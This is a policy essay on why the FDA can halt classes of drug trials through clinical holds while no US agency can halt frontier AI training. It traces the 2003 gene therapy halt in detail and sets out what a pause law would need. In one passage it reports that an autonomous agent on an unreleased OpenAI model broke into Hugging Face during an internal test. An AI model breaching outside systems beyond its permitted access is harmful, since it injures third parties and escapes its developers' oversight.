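# Why drug regulators can halt a class of trials while no one can halt frontier AI training, and what law a pause would need

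## What a regulator needs before it can order a halt

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the US. It also supervises the testing of unapproved medicines in people, and it can halt one trial or every trial of a given type. In January 2003 it suspended 27 gene therapy trials in a single day (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*). As of early December 2026, no US agency has clear legal authority to stop a company from training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. The frontier training runs that stopped in 2026 did so because the companies chose to stop them. An export-control order took two models offline in June 2026, but both were already on the market.

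Testing an unapproved drug in people is unlawful without an exemption, so the FDA can halt a trial by suspending the exemption. Training an AI model is lawful by default, so there is no exemption to suspend, and a regulator would need a separate legal power to halt it.

### The drug side: a ban with an exemption

Legally, a drug is a product meant to treat, prevent or diagnose disease. A biologic is a product made from living material, such as a vaccine or a gene therapy. The internal procedure for the FDA's biologics centre is based on the premise that biologics, like other drugs, need approval first. A modality is a type of treatment defined by how it works, regardless of which disease it targets or which company makes it. Gene therapy with retroviral vectors is one modality, in which a disabled virus carries a gene into a patient's cells and inserts it permanently into their DNA. By 2003,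 researchers had tried this technique against inherited immune deficiencies, AIDS and cancer, and all of those trials belonged to the same modality.

Section 355(a), in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Lawyers call this a default ban. On its own, it would make approval impossible, because a company needs results from human trials to win approval and has to ship the unapproved drug to run them. Section 355(i) therefore directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through the FDA, to exempt drugs meant solely for research by qualified experts.

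A sponsor secures the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the FDA's current trial regulations, defines a sponsor as the person who "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". A sponsor may be a company, a university, a government agency or a single doctor. No one may give the drug to a human subject until the IND takes effect, which happens 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. The agency objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order to the sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way.

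The statute now expressly authorizes the FDA to impose a hold "at any time", but the agency was imposing holds before Congress wrote that authority into law. Its 1987 rule on INDs provided for them, and the statute's hold clause preserves the grounds that the agency had set by regulation before 21 November 1997. This history matters to anyone drafting a similar law because an agency that administers an exemption can make the power to order a halt one of its conditions, while an agency with nothing to administer would need another legal basis for that power.

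### The AI side: a lawful act

A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The term "training run" covers the long first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Engineers measure a run's size in operations, or single arithmetic steps, and several bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 of them. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need about 116 days.

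Once the weights exist, a developer can deploy the model, which means making it available to people outside the company, or use it internally, for example to write software or run experiments. A developer can use a model internally for months without ever releasing it.

No federal law requires permission for any of these steps, so there is no permission to suspend. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, found no clear provision for stopping domestic AI training in the president's emergency powers or in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Some of the emergency powers have limits that would make it hard to shut down computer programs at all. He concluded that Congress would probably have to pass a new law. His piece is a short commentary and more than two years old, and the export-control order of June 2026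 shows that existing powers can extend further than he allowed. But that order applied to released models, so his point about training still stands.

Congress is considering bills to halt or slow frontier AI but has passed none. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Both were still in committee in November 2026. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory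 licensing of new models before release. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues were also unsure on 1 December what form an AI law would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

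### Seven parts of a working power

The FDA's ability to stop a class of trials depends on more than the default ban. The arrangement has seven components, each of which an AI statute would have to supply in some form.

1. A default ban, or failing that an express power to stop. Advice is no substitute. In January 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also wrote to gene therapy investigators, and its letter covered more kinds of cell than the FDA's hold did. But the NIH could only urge. As BioWorld explained at the time, the authority to stop trials belonged to the FDA. The minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (2003), the NIH's expert panel on gene transfer, record that one researcher, Dr June, voluntarily stopped an HIV trial after the letter. A colleague who carried on would have defied no order.

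2. A defined class. Everyone concerned has to be able to tell which projects the order covers. The FDA drew its class in 2003 by technique (retroviral vectors in blood-forming stem cells) and ignored the disease. The AI bills draw theirs by operations or by money.

3. A known responsible party. An order needs an addressee who can carry it out. The sponsor fills that role in a trial, and because every sponsor has filed an IND, the agency knows whom to call before anything goes wrong. An AI model may have one company that trains it, another that owns the chips, and a third that fine-tunes the weights later.

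4. A duty to report danger. Sponsors must tell the FDA about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction within seven days of learning of it, and about other serious unexpected ones within fifteen. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies fifteen days to report a covered incident. Without some such duty a regulator learns of trouble from the press, or from the company when the company sees fit.

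5. A standard for stopping. The statutory test for a hold is an "unreasonable risk" to the people in the trial, weighed against such things as the disease and the state of the patients' health. The regulations add a ground that is easy to overlook: the FDA may also impose a hold because the IND does not contain enough information to assess the risk. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of animal data too thin to support the planned dose. Under that ground the sponsor bears the cost of ignorance. An emergency order against a lawful activity usually works the other way round, since the government has to show the danger first.

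6. A fast procedure, with penalties behind it. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. When the agency wrote the 1987 rule, one commenter wanted holds to wait, except where subjects' safety or rights were at stake, until the sponsor had used up every appeal. The FDA's answer, in FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, was that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. Under the present rule the hold comes first and the sponsor asks for reconsideration afterwards. A sponsor that breaks the rules risks termination of its IND, and then the default ban applies again in full. A law without a default ban has to create its own deterrent, and the AI Kill Switch Act proposes up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

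7. A way to resume. A trial restarts only when the FDA tells the sponsor that it may, and silence does not count as consent. In return the agency must answer within 30 days once the sponsor has responded fully to the problems it cited. The sponsor can therefore work its way out of a hold. Under the pause in H.R. 10538 as The Standard describes it, a developer could do nothing of the kind, because the pause would last until the government had finished building a department.

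These parts depend on one another. A reporting duty has little force if nobody knows who owes the report, and a telephone order is useless if the class is so vaguely defined that recipients can dispute whether they are in it. The default ban matters most because it forces sponsors to identify themselves and hand over information before they begin. A drafter who chooses an express emergency power instead of the ban has to create the register, the reporting duty and the sanctions separately.

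### Where the gate stands

The FDA's power to block drug research begins at the point where a drug is first tested in people. Its regulations define a clinical investigation as an experiment involving "one or more human subjects", and they exempt a drug intended solely for test-tube work or laboratory animals, provided the shipper follows a separate set of rules. A chemist can invent a molecule, make it and give it to mice without an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA cannot use a clinical hold to stop that work.

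For drugs, dosing is a sensible point at which to require permission, because a trial drug does its harm mainly to the people who take it. Stopping the dosing stops the danger, while the laboratory work that might explain it can continue. Members of the NIH panel asked for this in February 2003. Dr Sorensen, a panel member, thought that gene transfer was no longer justified for the immune deficiency until more was known, and also called for more test-tube experiments on where the inserted genes land.

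In AI, the nearest equivalent of the first dose is deployment, so a law that closely copied the drug model would apply its check at that point. The AI Kill Switch Act is close to this approach. It covers systems that an operator offers to others, and one of its two tests for coverage is that the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A model still in training fails that test because it has earned nothing.

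A deployment gate would miss events like the one that preceded the bill. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, which drew on reporting by Roll Call, the agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. The system therefore affected people outside the company before a deployment gate would have applied. The bill's definition of a covered incident also leaves out structured testing.

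One reply is to count internal use as exposure and move the regulatory checkpoint back to the first time a developer runs a finished model on a network. This keeps the drug analogy mostly intact, and it would have covered a case like Hugging Face. It helps less with training, because a model is already operating before anyone would call it finished. During reinforcement learning, it acts, sometimes using software tools, and receives scores for what it does. Training therefore has no clear point, like the first injection in a drug trial, that separates making the model from using it.

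An order to stop training is therefore much closer to an order to stop laboratory work than to a clinical hold, and the IND rules contain no precedent for it. Researchers would also learn less under a training halt than under a clinical hold. A hold on dosing leaves them free to study the drug, whereas a broad ban on training would stop safety researchers who need to train or fine-tune models to study them, unless the statute exempted that work.

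Before a first human trial, the FDA can also require reports of laboratory and animal tests "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing". The drug already exists by then and has been examined. An AI model doesn't exist before its training run, so a regulator deciding whether to allow the run would have to judge from smaller or earlier models, or let it start and examine partly trained versions along the way. A regulator applying an "unreasonable risk" standard for halting a run would have to rely on that kind of forecast.

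## How a clinical hold works, step by step

The FDA's power to halt a trial is part of the research exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. For most drugs, the relevant provisions are all in one section of the U.S. Code, 21 U.S.C. 355: the ban in subsection (a), the exemption in subsection (i), and the power to impose a hold in paragraph (i)(3). Biologics fall under a separate ban in 42 U.S.C. 262(a)(1), which prohibits putting an unlicensed biologic into interstate commerce, and 262(a)(3) directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exempt biologics under investigation. The FDA runs both exemptions through one set of regulations, part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, so a gene therapy and an ordinary tablet go through the same hold procedure.

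Congress added paragraph (i)(3) in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section lists no changes to the paragraph from 2007 to 2025. The matching regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, last changed in 2009, according to the eCFR text of 16 June 2026.

### Thirty days to object

An IND must describe the trial's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests, and the sponsor must certify that its safety reports are accurate. The statute used to require animal data, but since December 2022 it has required "nonclinical tests," which can include other laboratory methods. How much information the FDA expects depends on how novel the drug is, what risks are known or suspected, and how far development has gone.

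If the agency does not respond during the 30-day review, the trial may begin, which protects sponsors from a slow regulator. After a hold, the trial cannot proceed until the agency allows it, so patients are protected even if the agency is slow to respond.

The FDA is now trying to make it easier to start trials. On 15 September the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions and lets reviewers examine parts of an application before the formal filing, partly to find problems early enough to avoid a hold in the 30-day window. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, explains that the pilot leaves the FDA's authority over INDs unchanged. It adds that the agency suggested an alternative to the IND for some Phase 1 trials in its fiscal 2027 budget submission. If Congress took that up, it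 would have to decide whether the FDA could still put those trials on hold.

### What the sponsor has to report

Most of what the FDA learns about a running trial comes from reports that start with the investigator, usually the doctor who runs the trial at one hospital or clinic. The investigator must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event, whether or not the drug looks responsible. Serious events are deaths, immediate risks of death, hospital stays, lasting disabilities, birth defects and other events that doctors judge comparable.

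The sponsor must then decide whether any evidence suggests that the drug caused the event, and whether the event was unexpected. A single case can be enough to suggest causation if the event is rare and known as a typical drug reaction, such as severe liver injury. Whether an event is unexpected depends on the investigator brochure, in which the sponsor sets out the drug's known risks for the trial's doctors. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the event is unexpected because it is much more severe. An event is also unexpected if the brochure mentions it as a problem of the drug's class but not of this particular drug, so the sponsor can't use the class's known risks as a reason to leave out a report.

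A sponsor must report an unexpected reaction that kills a patient or threatens life within seven calendar days of first receiving the information. For everything else that qualifies for reporting, it has fifteen days from when it determines that the information qualifies. The 15-day deadline gives the sponsor some leeway because it controls when it makes that determination, although it must review and investigate safety information promptly. The 15-day report goes to the FDA and every investigator to whom the sponsor supplies the drug.

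The duty extends beyond the sponsor's own trial to findings from any clinical study, animal experiment or laboratory test that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug, no matter who did the work. The sponsor must keep up with the scientific literature, unpublished papers and reports from foreign regulators. It must also report any clinically important rise in the rate of a reaction already listed in the brochure. In each report, the sponsor must identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them.

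The regulations also remove one reason for sponsors to withhold safety reports. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor can still deny that it did. Without that rule, a company's lawyers would have grounds to argue over every filing.

Sponsors must also monitor their trials, and sometimes stop them without waiting for an order. A sponsor that finds an investigator breaking the protocol must secure compliance or end that investigator's part in the trial. A sponsor that concludes that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must discontinue the trials concerned as soon as possible, and within five working days at the latest. It must also notify the FDA, the investigators and the hospitals' review boards (the committees that approve research on people), and account for the remaining stock. This rule is again weak because the five days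 start only when the sponsor reaches that conclusion. A regulator therefore needs its own power to stop trials when a sponsor doesn't reach it.

Many sponsors hire contract research organisations to run their trials. A sponsor may transfer its duties to a contractor, but only in writing, and any duty the document omits stays with the sponsor. The contractor answers to the FDA for the duties it takes on. One of the two companies is therefore always responsible for each duty, which is a useful model for AI projects that several firms share.

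### Grounds for a hold

The FDA has more grounds for stopping later trials than early ones. Phase 1 is the first use of a drug in people, generally 20 to 80 of them. Phase 2 looks for evidence that the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 may enrol several thousand. In Phase 1 the FDA may impose a hold if:

- people in the trial face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
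- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial;
- the investigator brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete;
- the IND contains too little information to assess the risks;
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA may also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Trials in these phases are partly meant to produce evidence for approval, and a trial that cannot do so needlessly exposes patients to risk.

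A further list of grounds for a hold applies to studies that lack an adequate and well-controlled design, meaning one that can reliably show whether the drug works. The FDA may hold such a study because it draws patients away from a better one, because there isn't enough of the drug for both, or because another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk in the same patients. It may also hold one because the Commissioner, who heads the agency, finds that the study would not be in the public interest. These grounds let the FDA ration patients and drug supplies among competing studies, and they have little to do with danger.

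The statute uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", while the regulation uses "unreasonable and significant risk". Under the regulation, a sponsor can argue that a small risk does not justify a hold, even if it serves no purpose. The statute leaves less room for that argument. Anyone borrowing the phrase for another law should choose deliberately between the two versions.

Both versions of the main test cover only risk to the people in the trial. An AI law that copied this test would leave out harm to outsiders, who are the people most likely to suffer from a dangerous model.

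The FDA can impose a clinical hold before it has proof of a problem. FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) covers doctors who falsify data, enrol unsuitable patients or fail to report serious reactions. In those cases, the agency considers how serious the violation is for patients and how certain it is that the violation happened. Credible preliminary evidence may justify a hold while inspectors find out more. A sponsor can also receive a hold when it has followed every rule and there has been no misconduct.

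### The order itself

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before it imposes a hold. The FDA reported in October 2000 guidance that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring. The sponsor may ignore the agency's requests during these talks, but the requests become binding when the agency attaches a hold order.

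An official acting for the director of the division that reviews the drug usually gives the order in a telephone conference, and must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reasons. A letter follows with the full reasons, and since 1997 the statute has also required the agency to specify the information it relied on.

A division director can halt trials of an experimental drug by telephone. For a drug already on sale, section 355(e) allows an immediate suspension of approval only if the Secretary, a member of the cabinet, finds an imminent hazard to public health, and the Secretary cannot delegate that decision. Congress made the power easier to use at the stage when fewer people depend on the product and the agency knows less about it.

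A complete hold stops all clinical work under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one protocol, one dose or one hospital. One objector to the FDA's draft rule asked whether a single unqualified investigator would halt a study that had six. The agency replied in its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part, and it changed the rule so that the first call must name the studies affected.

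A clinical hold applies to one sponsor's trials at a time. Neither the statute nor the regulation provides for an order covering a whole class of drugs, so a class-wide halt like the one in 2003 has to consist of many individual holds.

When the order arrives, the sponsor may not start any new patient on the drug. Patients already taking it should stop, unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. That exception matters when stopping suddenly would be dangerous, or when the drug seems to be keeping someone alive. The rule suits drugs that patients can stop taking, but a hold on a gene therapy that inserts itself into patients' cells protects only those who have not yet received it.

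### Getting a hold lifted

To get the hold lifted, the sponsor submits a complete response, which addresses every problem in the hold letter. Under the FDA's 2000 guidance, sponsors should send three copies, leave out every other issue, and type CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE in large bold letters at the top of the cover letter.

The 1997 Act set the 30-day limit on the FDA's answer, and the agency added it to its rules in a December 1998 notice (Federal Register, 1998). For commercial INDs, the FDA also set targets of meeting the limit for at least 75 percent of complete responses in fiscal 1998 and at least 90 percent in the following four years.

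The limit is weaker than it looks because the clock starts only when the FDA considers the response complete. If the FDA finds something missing, it must tell the sponsor within 30 days of receiving the response, and a new clock starts when the missing material arrives. The clock may also restart if the sponsor sends extra information during the review. If the agency misses the deadline, a reviewer calls the sponsor to explain the delay, and the trial stays on hold.

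A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, starting with the reviewing division. It may then take procedural complaints to an ombudsman and raise scientific ones in a meeting with the responsible officials and their managers. The sponsor may bring its own experts and suggest outside advisers, whom the FDA can choose whether to invite. Section 355(h) provides a right of appeal to a federal court when the FDA refuses or withdraws approval of a drug, but it does not mention holds. A sponsor that wanted to challenge a hold in court would therefore have to rely on the general law for challenging agency decisions.

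If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. The sponsor can reactivate it by filing a new plan and waiting 30 days, as with a new application. If the IND stays inactive for five years, the FDA may propose to terminate it.

Termination is a heavier sanction than a hold, and sponsors have more protection against it. The FDA must normally propose it in writing and allow 30 days for an explanation or correction. If the sponsor responds but doesn't persuade the agency, it can have a formal hearing. The grounds are wider than for a hold and include untrue statements, missing reports and breaches of any other applicable requirement. Once an IND is terminated, the sponsor must end every trial under it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination* section as it stood on 9 July 2026.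 If a trial poses an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, the FDA can terminate the IND without prior notice or a hearing, but it must offer a hearing afterwards on whether to reinstate it.

### Objections to the 1987 rule

The FDA took comments on a draft before issuing its final rule in 1987. Several commenters supported writing the hold procedure into the regulations, but a number objected to the proposed grounds and procedure. Several wanted stronger safeguards and a better way to appeal.

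Commenters disagreed about whether the FDA should be able to halt a study for poor design. Some said it should not stop a study over scientific quality when sponsors had put time and money into it and nobody was in danger. Another wanted the same ground to apply to Phase 1, because nobody can judge the safety of a badly planned study. The FDA kept the ground for later phases but left it out of Phase 1 to avoid impeding innovation. It argued that the "clearly deficient" standard would deter casual use, since the agency would have to show that the defect was critical to the study's purpose.

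The FDA also acknowledged that some safety problems, such as poor manufacturing, were listed as grounds for termination but not for a hold. It explained that it could still impose a hold whenever these problems created an unreasonable and significant risk. The specific grounds therefore do not limit the general one, which leaves the criteria open-ended. Open-ended criteria are still easier to defend than a closed list would have been, because nobody writing rules in 1987 could have listed every way a new kind of treatment might hurt people.

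The argument over procedure was mainly about how much notice sponsors should get before a hold. One commenter complained that the FDA's promise to "attempt to discuss" a problem could mean no more than a casual telephone call. The commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold on safety grounds, longer notice of other holds, and a right to speak to the responsible official first. The FDA refused these requests, along with one for a full hearing before most holds took effect. It replied that the right amount of notice depended on how close the danger was and who was available. It also pointed out that a new trial could start after 30 days and that a sponsor could then change it substantially without warning the agency.

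The objectors won some points. The FDA agreed to give a brief reason at once and a written one later, and to let officials lift a hold by telephone. But it doubled the deadline for the written explanation from the 15 days in its draft to 30. It had also tried a formal appeals process for more than a year, but sponsors rarely used it successfully, so the agency replaced it with the ombudsman and informal meetings.

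The FDA has a strong case for imposing a hold without a prior hearing, because patients taking a dangerous drug could die during the delay. But this does not explain why a sponsor should have no right to a hearing soon afterwards. The same regulations give that right to a sponsor whose IND the FDA terminates in an emergency, while a sponsor whose trial stays on hold for a year can only ask for reconsideration. Congress partly addressed this in 1997 by requiring the FDA to give reasons for a hold and to answer within 30 days when a sponsor asks to lift it, but it did not add a right to a hearing or a route to court.

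### Why sponsors obey

Formally, the government can enforce a hold through the courts. The drug law prohibits shipping a drug in breach of section 355, and the government can ask a federal judge for an injunction against further breaches, seize the drug, or prosecute those responsible (21 U.S.C. 331 to 334).

These remedies are slow. In its 2004 guidance, the FDA estimated that a civil or criminal case against an investigator takes several months and frequently years. Disqualifying an investigator also takes many months or years, and the investigator may continue treating trial patients during that time. The agency gave this as its reason for using holds in misconduct cases. Because the hold is a substitute for going to court, its everyday force must come from something other than court action.

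Sponsors probably obey a hold mainly because they need the FDA's approval later. A company runs trials so that it can sell the drug, which it can't do until the FDA has examined full reports of those trials. A sponsor that defied a hold would have to submit its evidence to the agency it had defied. It would also risk losing its IND, which is its only lawful way to supply the drug to patients. Doctors also have reason to refuse to take part, because an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules can lose the right to conduct studies supporting applications for any product the FDA regulates, from drugs and medical devices to infant formula.

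This ranking is inferred from sponsors' incentives, since nobody can directly observe why a sponsor complies. It also fits some sponsors better than others. A university doctor testing an old drug out of scientific interest may never seek approval, so the threat to future research matters more to that doctor. An AI developer that needed nothing further from its regulator would face neither pressure.

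### How often the FDA uses it

There is little public information on how often the FDA imposes clinical holds. The agency's explanation of holds lists grounds and examples but gives no yearly count and no split between complete and partial holds. In its guidance, the agency wrote only that discussion settles most potential holds and that it expected holds for investigator misconduct to be infrequent.

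The nearest large figure to a clinical hold rate is the share of stopped trials that were stopped for safety reasons. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort the stated reasons for 28,561 stopped trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, up to November 2021. It classed 977 of them, about 3.4 percent, as stopped for safety or side effects. Having too few patients was by far the most common reason, at about 37 percent. These numbers can't be used as a hold rate because they cover stops by anyone, including sponsors, and may leave out trials that resumed after a hold.

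Even a good count of clinical holds would understate the effect of the power to impose them, because it would miss sponsors that change a trial to avoid an expected hold, for example by adding blood tests after a reviewer calls.

### One trial, from adverse event to resumption

This example uses an invented trial with real deadlines. A company is testing a low and a high dose of a daily tablet for kidney disease in a Phase 2 trial at six hospitals.

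| Date in 2026 | What happens | Deadline or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A patient on the high dose develops life-threatening liver failure. The investigator tells the sponsor the same day. | Investigators report serious events immediately. |
| 4 March | The sponsor decides that the drug may be responsible. The brochure lists only raised liver enzymes, so the reaction is unexpected. | The 15-day clock starts and runs to 19 March. |
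| 6 March | The sponsor notifies the FDA. | The 7-day limit expires on 9 March. |
| 12 March | The sponsor learns of two liver injuries in another company's study of the same drug in Italy. It reports them with its own case to the FDA and all its investigators. | The limit for the Italian cases is 27 March. |
| 16 March | The FDA telephones and imposes a complete hold. It lets four patients reduce their dose gradually, because stopping at once would endanger them. | The FDA may skip prior discussion when the risk is immediate and serious. |
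| 8 April | The FDA's letter cites too few liver tests and weak support for the high dose. | The letter is due by 15 April. |
| 11 May | The sponsor proposes weekly liver tests but doesn't address the dose. | The FDA has until 10 June to call the response incomplete. |
| 22 May | The FDA calls to ask for the missing dose analysis. | The clock for a decision has not started. |
| 15 June | The sponsor submits a complete response. | The FDA must answer by 15 July. |
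| 13 July | The FDA releases the low dose and keeps the high dose on partial hold. | The sponsor may act on a telephone call, and a letter follows. |
| 27 July | The hospitals' review boards approve the new protocol, and dosing resumes. | Investigators need board approval for the changes. |

The low dose was on hold for 119 days, and the FDA's 30-day clock ran for only 28 of them. The sponsor spent most of the rest preparing its answers, and lost five weeks because the first one was incomplete. If the sponsor had never answered, the FDA could have moved the IND to inactive status from March 2027 and, five years after that, proposed to terminate it.

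## How the FDA stopped 27 gene therapy trials at once

In the summer of 2002, doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris found a leukaemia-like disease in a boy they had treated with gene therapy almost three years earlier. He had X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, or X-SCID, an inherited disorder that leaves infants without a working immune system. Alain Fischer's team had taken blood stem cells from his bone marrow, used a retroviral vector to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and put the cells back. The treatment had restored immunity in nine of the trial's eleven children, and researchers regarded it as gene therapy's first clear success.

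In September the FDA put on hold the three US trials that most resembled Fischer's. Only one had begun treating patients, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA's gene therapy office, said then that the potential benefits of other gene therapy trials still outweighed the risks. An FDA advisory committee met on 10 October and advised that even the three SCID trials could go ahead, with new consent forms and monitoring for leukaemia. None had restarted when a second child in Paris fell ill.

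The FDA learned of the second case on 20 December 2002 (Science, 2003). On 14 January 2003, 25 days later, it extended the hold to every active US trial that used retroviral vectors to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. Until then, the 27 trials could lawfully go on treating patients. Noguchi told Pollack that the FDA had waited because it knew the impact of such a step and wanted to evaluate the risks and benefits thoroughly first.

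The figure of 27 is fairly well supported. The minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which heard Noguchi on 10 February, record three SCID trials on hold and then "an additional 27". The total of 30 was about half of the 60 US trials using retroviruses and 15 percent of the roughly 200 gene therapy trials then under way. But the FDA's announcement gave no number, and the Washington Post described 27 as Noguchi's estimate. The table in Science lists four US SCID trials on hold, so one of them probably belonged to the 27. These figures count trials, and one IND can cover several, so the FDA may have needed fewer than 27 orders.

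### One decision, many orders

The FDA announced the halt in a Talk Paper, a document its press office wrote to help staff answer public questions. Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003) reprinted it in full. According to the Talk Paper, the FDA had that day placed "all active gene therapy trials" of the relevant type on clinical hold. This wording sounds like a single order against a technique.

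But under the regulation in the eCFR, a hold binds only the sponsor that receives it, and a press document marked as subject to change could not have bound anyone. So legally, the halt was almost certainly one policy decision that officials carried out through separate holds. Each hold had to name the studies it covered, so officials could not just name the technique and leave sponsors to work out whether they were affected.

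Because the orders were separate, a sponsor that thought its trial was too different from the French one could contest its own hold without affecting the other 26. The FDA offered to consider requests to resume trials for fatal or life-threatening disorders that had no viable alternative treatment. Every sponsor that wanted to resume would have to tell past and new patients about the two French cases and present a plan to monitor for leukaemia. Noguchi said the agency might release some trials before its advisers met on 28 February, if stopping them seemed likely to do patients more harm than continuing.

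The FDA could also put new trials of the same technique on hold, because anyone who wanted to start one had to file an investigational new drug application (IND) or amend an existing one. The combined effect was close to a temporary ban on the technique, although no statute or regulation gave the FDA the power to impose one.

Halting trials one by one has weaknesses that a single class order would not. A trial that the FDA overlooked could lawfully have continued. The agency also had to explain each hold separately and review each sponsor's response within 30 days. That is manageable for 27 trials, most of them at universities and hospitals. It would be much harder with thousands of projects, or if one firm could challenge its order in court while its competitors obeyed theirs.

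### How the FDA found the trials

The FDA could act against the whole class because it already had a file on every lawful trial. Seven months before the halt, FDA's *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System* (June 2002) reported more than 300 investigational new drug applications (INDs) for gene therapy over ten years, of which 188 were active. It classified the products by vector type, the gene carried, the cells involved, and whether doctors modified those cells outside the body or injected the vector directly. The agency needed only two of these features, a retroviral vector and blood stem cells, to define the class it stopped.

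The FDA had chosen the features for this kind of safety work. Most ordinary drugs are unique or similar to only a few others, so the agency could monitor them product by product. But gene therapies from unrelated sponsors often share a vector, so a danger found in one may be present in many others. The FDA therefore wanted to compare adverse events across sponsors.

Incomplete records made the halt harder to carry out. The FDA's tracking system was still being built, so staff were using a temporary database. Older files often lacked the necessary detail, and the agency had discovered that it was not reliably receiving updates on products under older investigational new drug applications (INDs). In March 2000, six months after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, the FDA wrote to every gene therapy sponsor to fill the gaps. Its *Dear Gene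 Therapy IND or Master File Sponsor Letter* (2000) gave them three months to list every batch of product, cell bank and virus bank they had ever made for use in studies.

That letter probably mattered as much as the computer system, because through it the FDA had done the slow work of finding out what each sponsor was making almost three years before it needed the answer. The FDA had been able to contact sponsors according to the type of vector they used for even longer. Its *Letter to Sponsors of an IND Using a Retroviral Vector* (1993) went to the same broad group a decade earlier.

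The warning came from Fischer, whose trial took place in Paris under French supervision, and not from the FDA's files. Noguchi praised him for telling the FDA promptly, and officials at the February meeting thanked him for sharing his results. Fischer had asked colleagues to keep the second case confidential until he had spoken to the families in his trial. If he had also kept it from regulators, the FDA would have had no reason to search its files, because none of the US trials had reported a similar illness.

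### A hold without evidence of harm

On the day of the halt, Noguchi said the agency saw "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". The FDA had reviewed the adverse event reports from all US studies using retroviral vectors and found no leukaemia caused by the treatment. The FDA needs a legal ground to impose a hold, so it may seem odd that it could stop the trials while saying it saw no evidence of actual risk to their subjects.

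But the French cases had revealed how the treatment could cause cancer. A retroviral vector inserts its gene at a largely unpredictable place in a cell's DNA. If it lands beside a gene that controls growth, it can switch that gene on, and the cell may begin to multiply. In January the early data suggested that this had happened to both boys. By the February meeting Christof von Kalle, who analysed the patients' cells with Fischer, could show that in each case the vector had landed in or near LMO2, a gene already linked to childhood leukaemia. He estimated that about one insertion in 100,000 would fall by chance where it could activate LMO2. The children received millions of modified cells, and he thought each child might have received 500 to 1,000 with such an insertion.

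Patients in the 27 trials also received blood stem cells with genes inserted at unpredictable places, so in principle they faced the same hazard. Nobody knew how often it would lead to cancer. Donald Kohn, a researcher with two trials on hold, estimated that more than 100 US patients had received stem cells modified with retroviruses, and none had developed a similar complication. He suggested that gene transfer might have become more efficient since the earlier trials, or that something about X-SCID or the inserted gene was responsible. The second explanation was plausible because the gene used in Paris helps T cells grow, which could give a damaged cell a further growth advantage. But both leukaemias appeared almost three years after treatment, so the absence of cancer in a recent trial offered limited reassurance.

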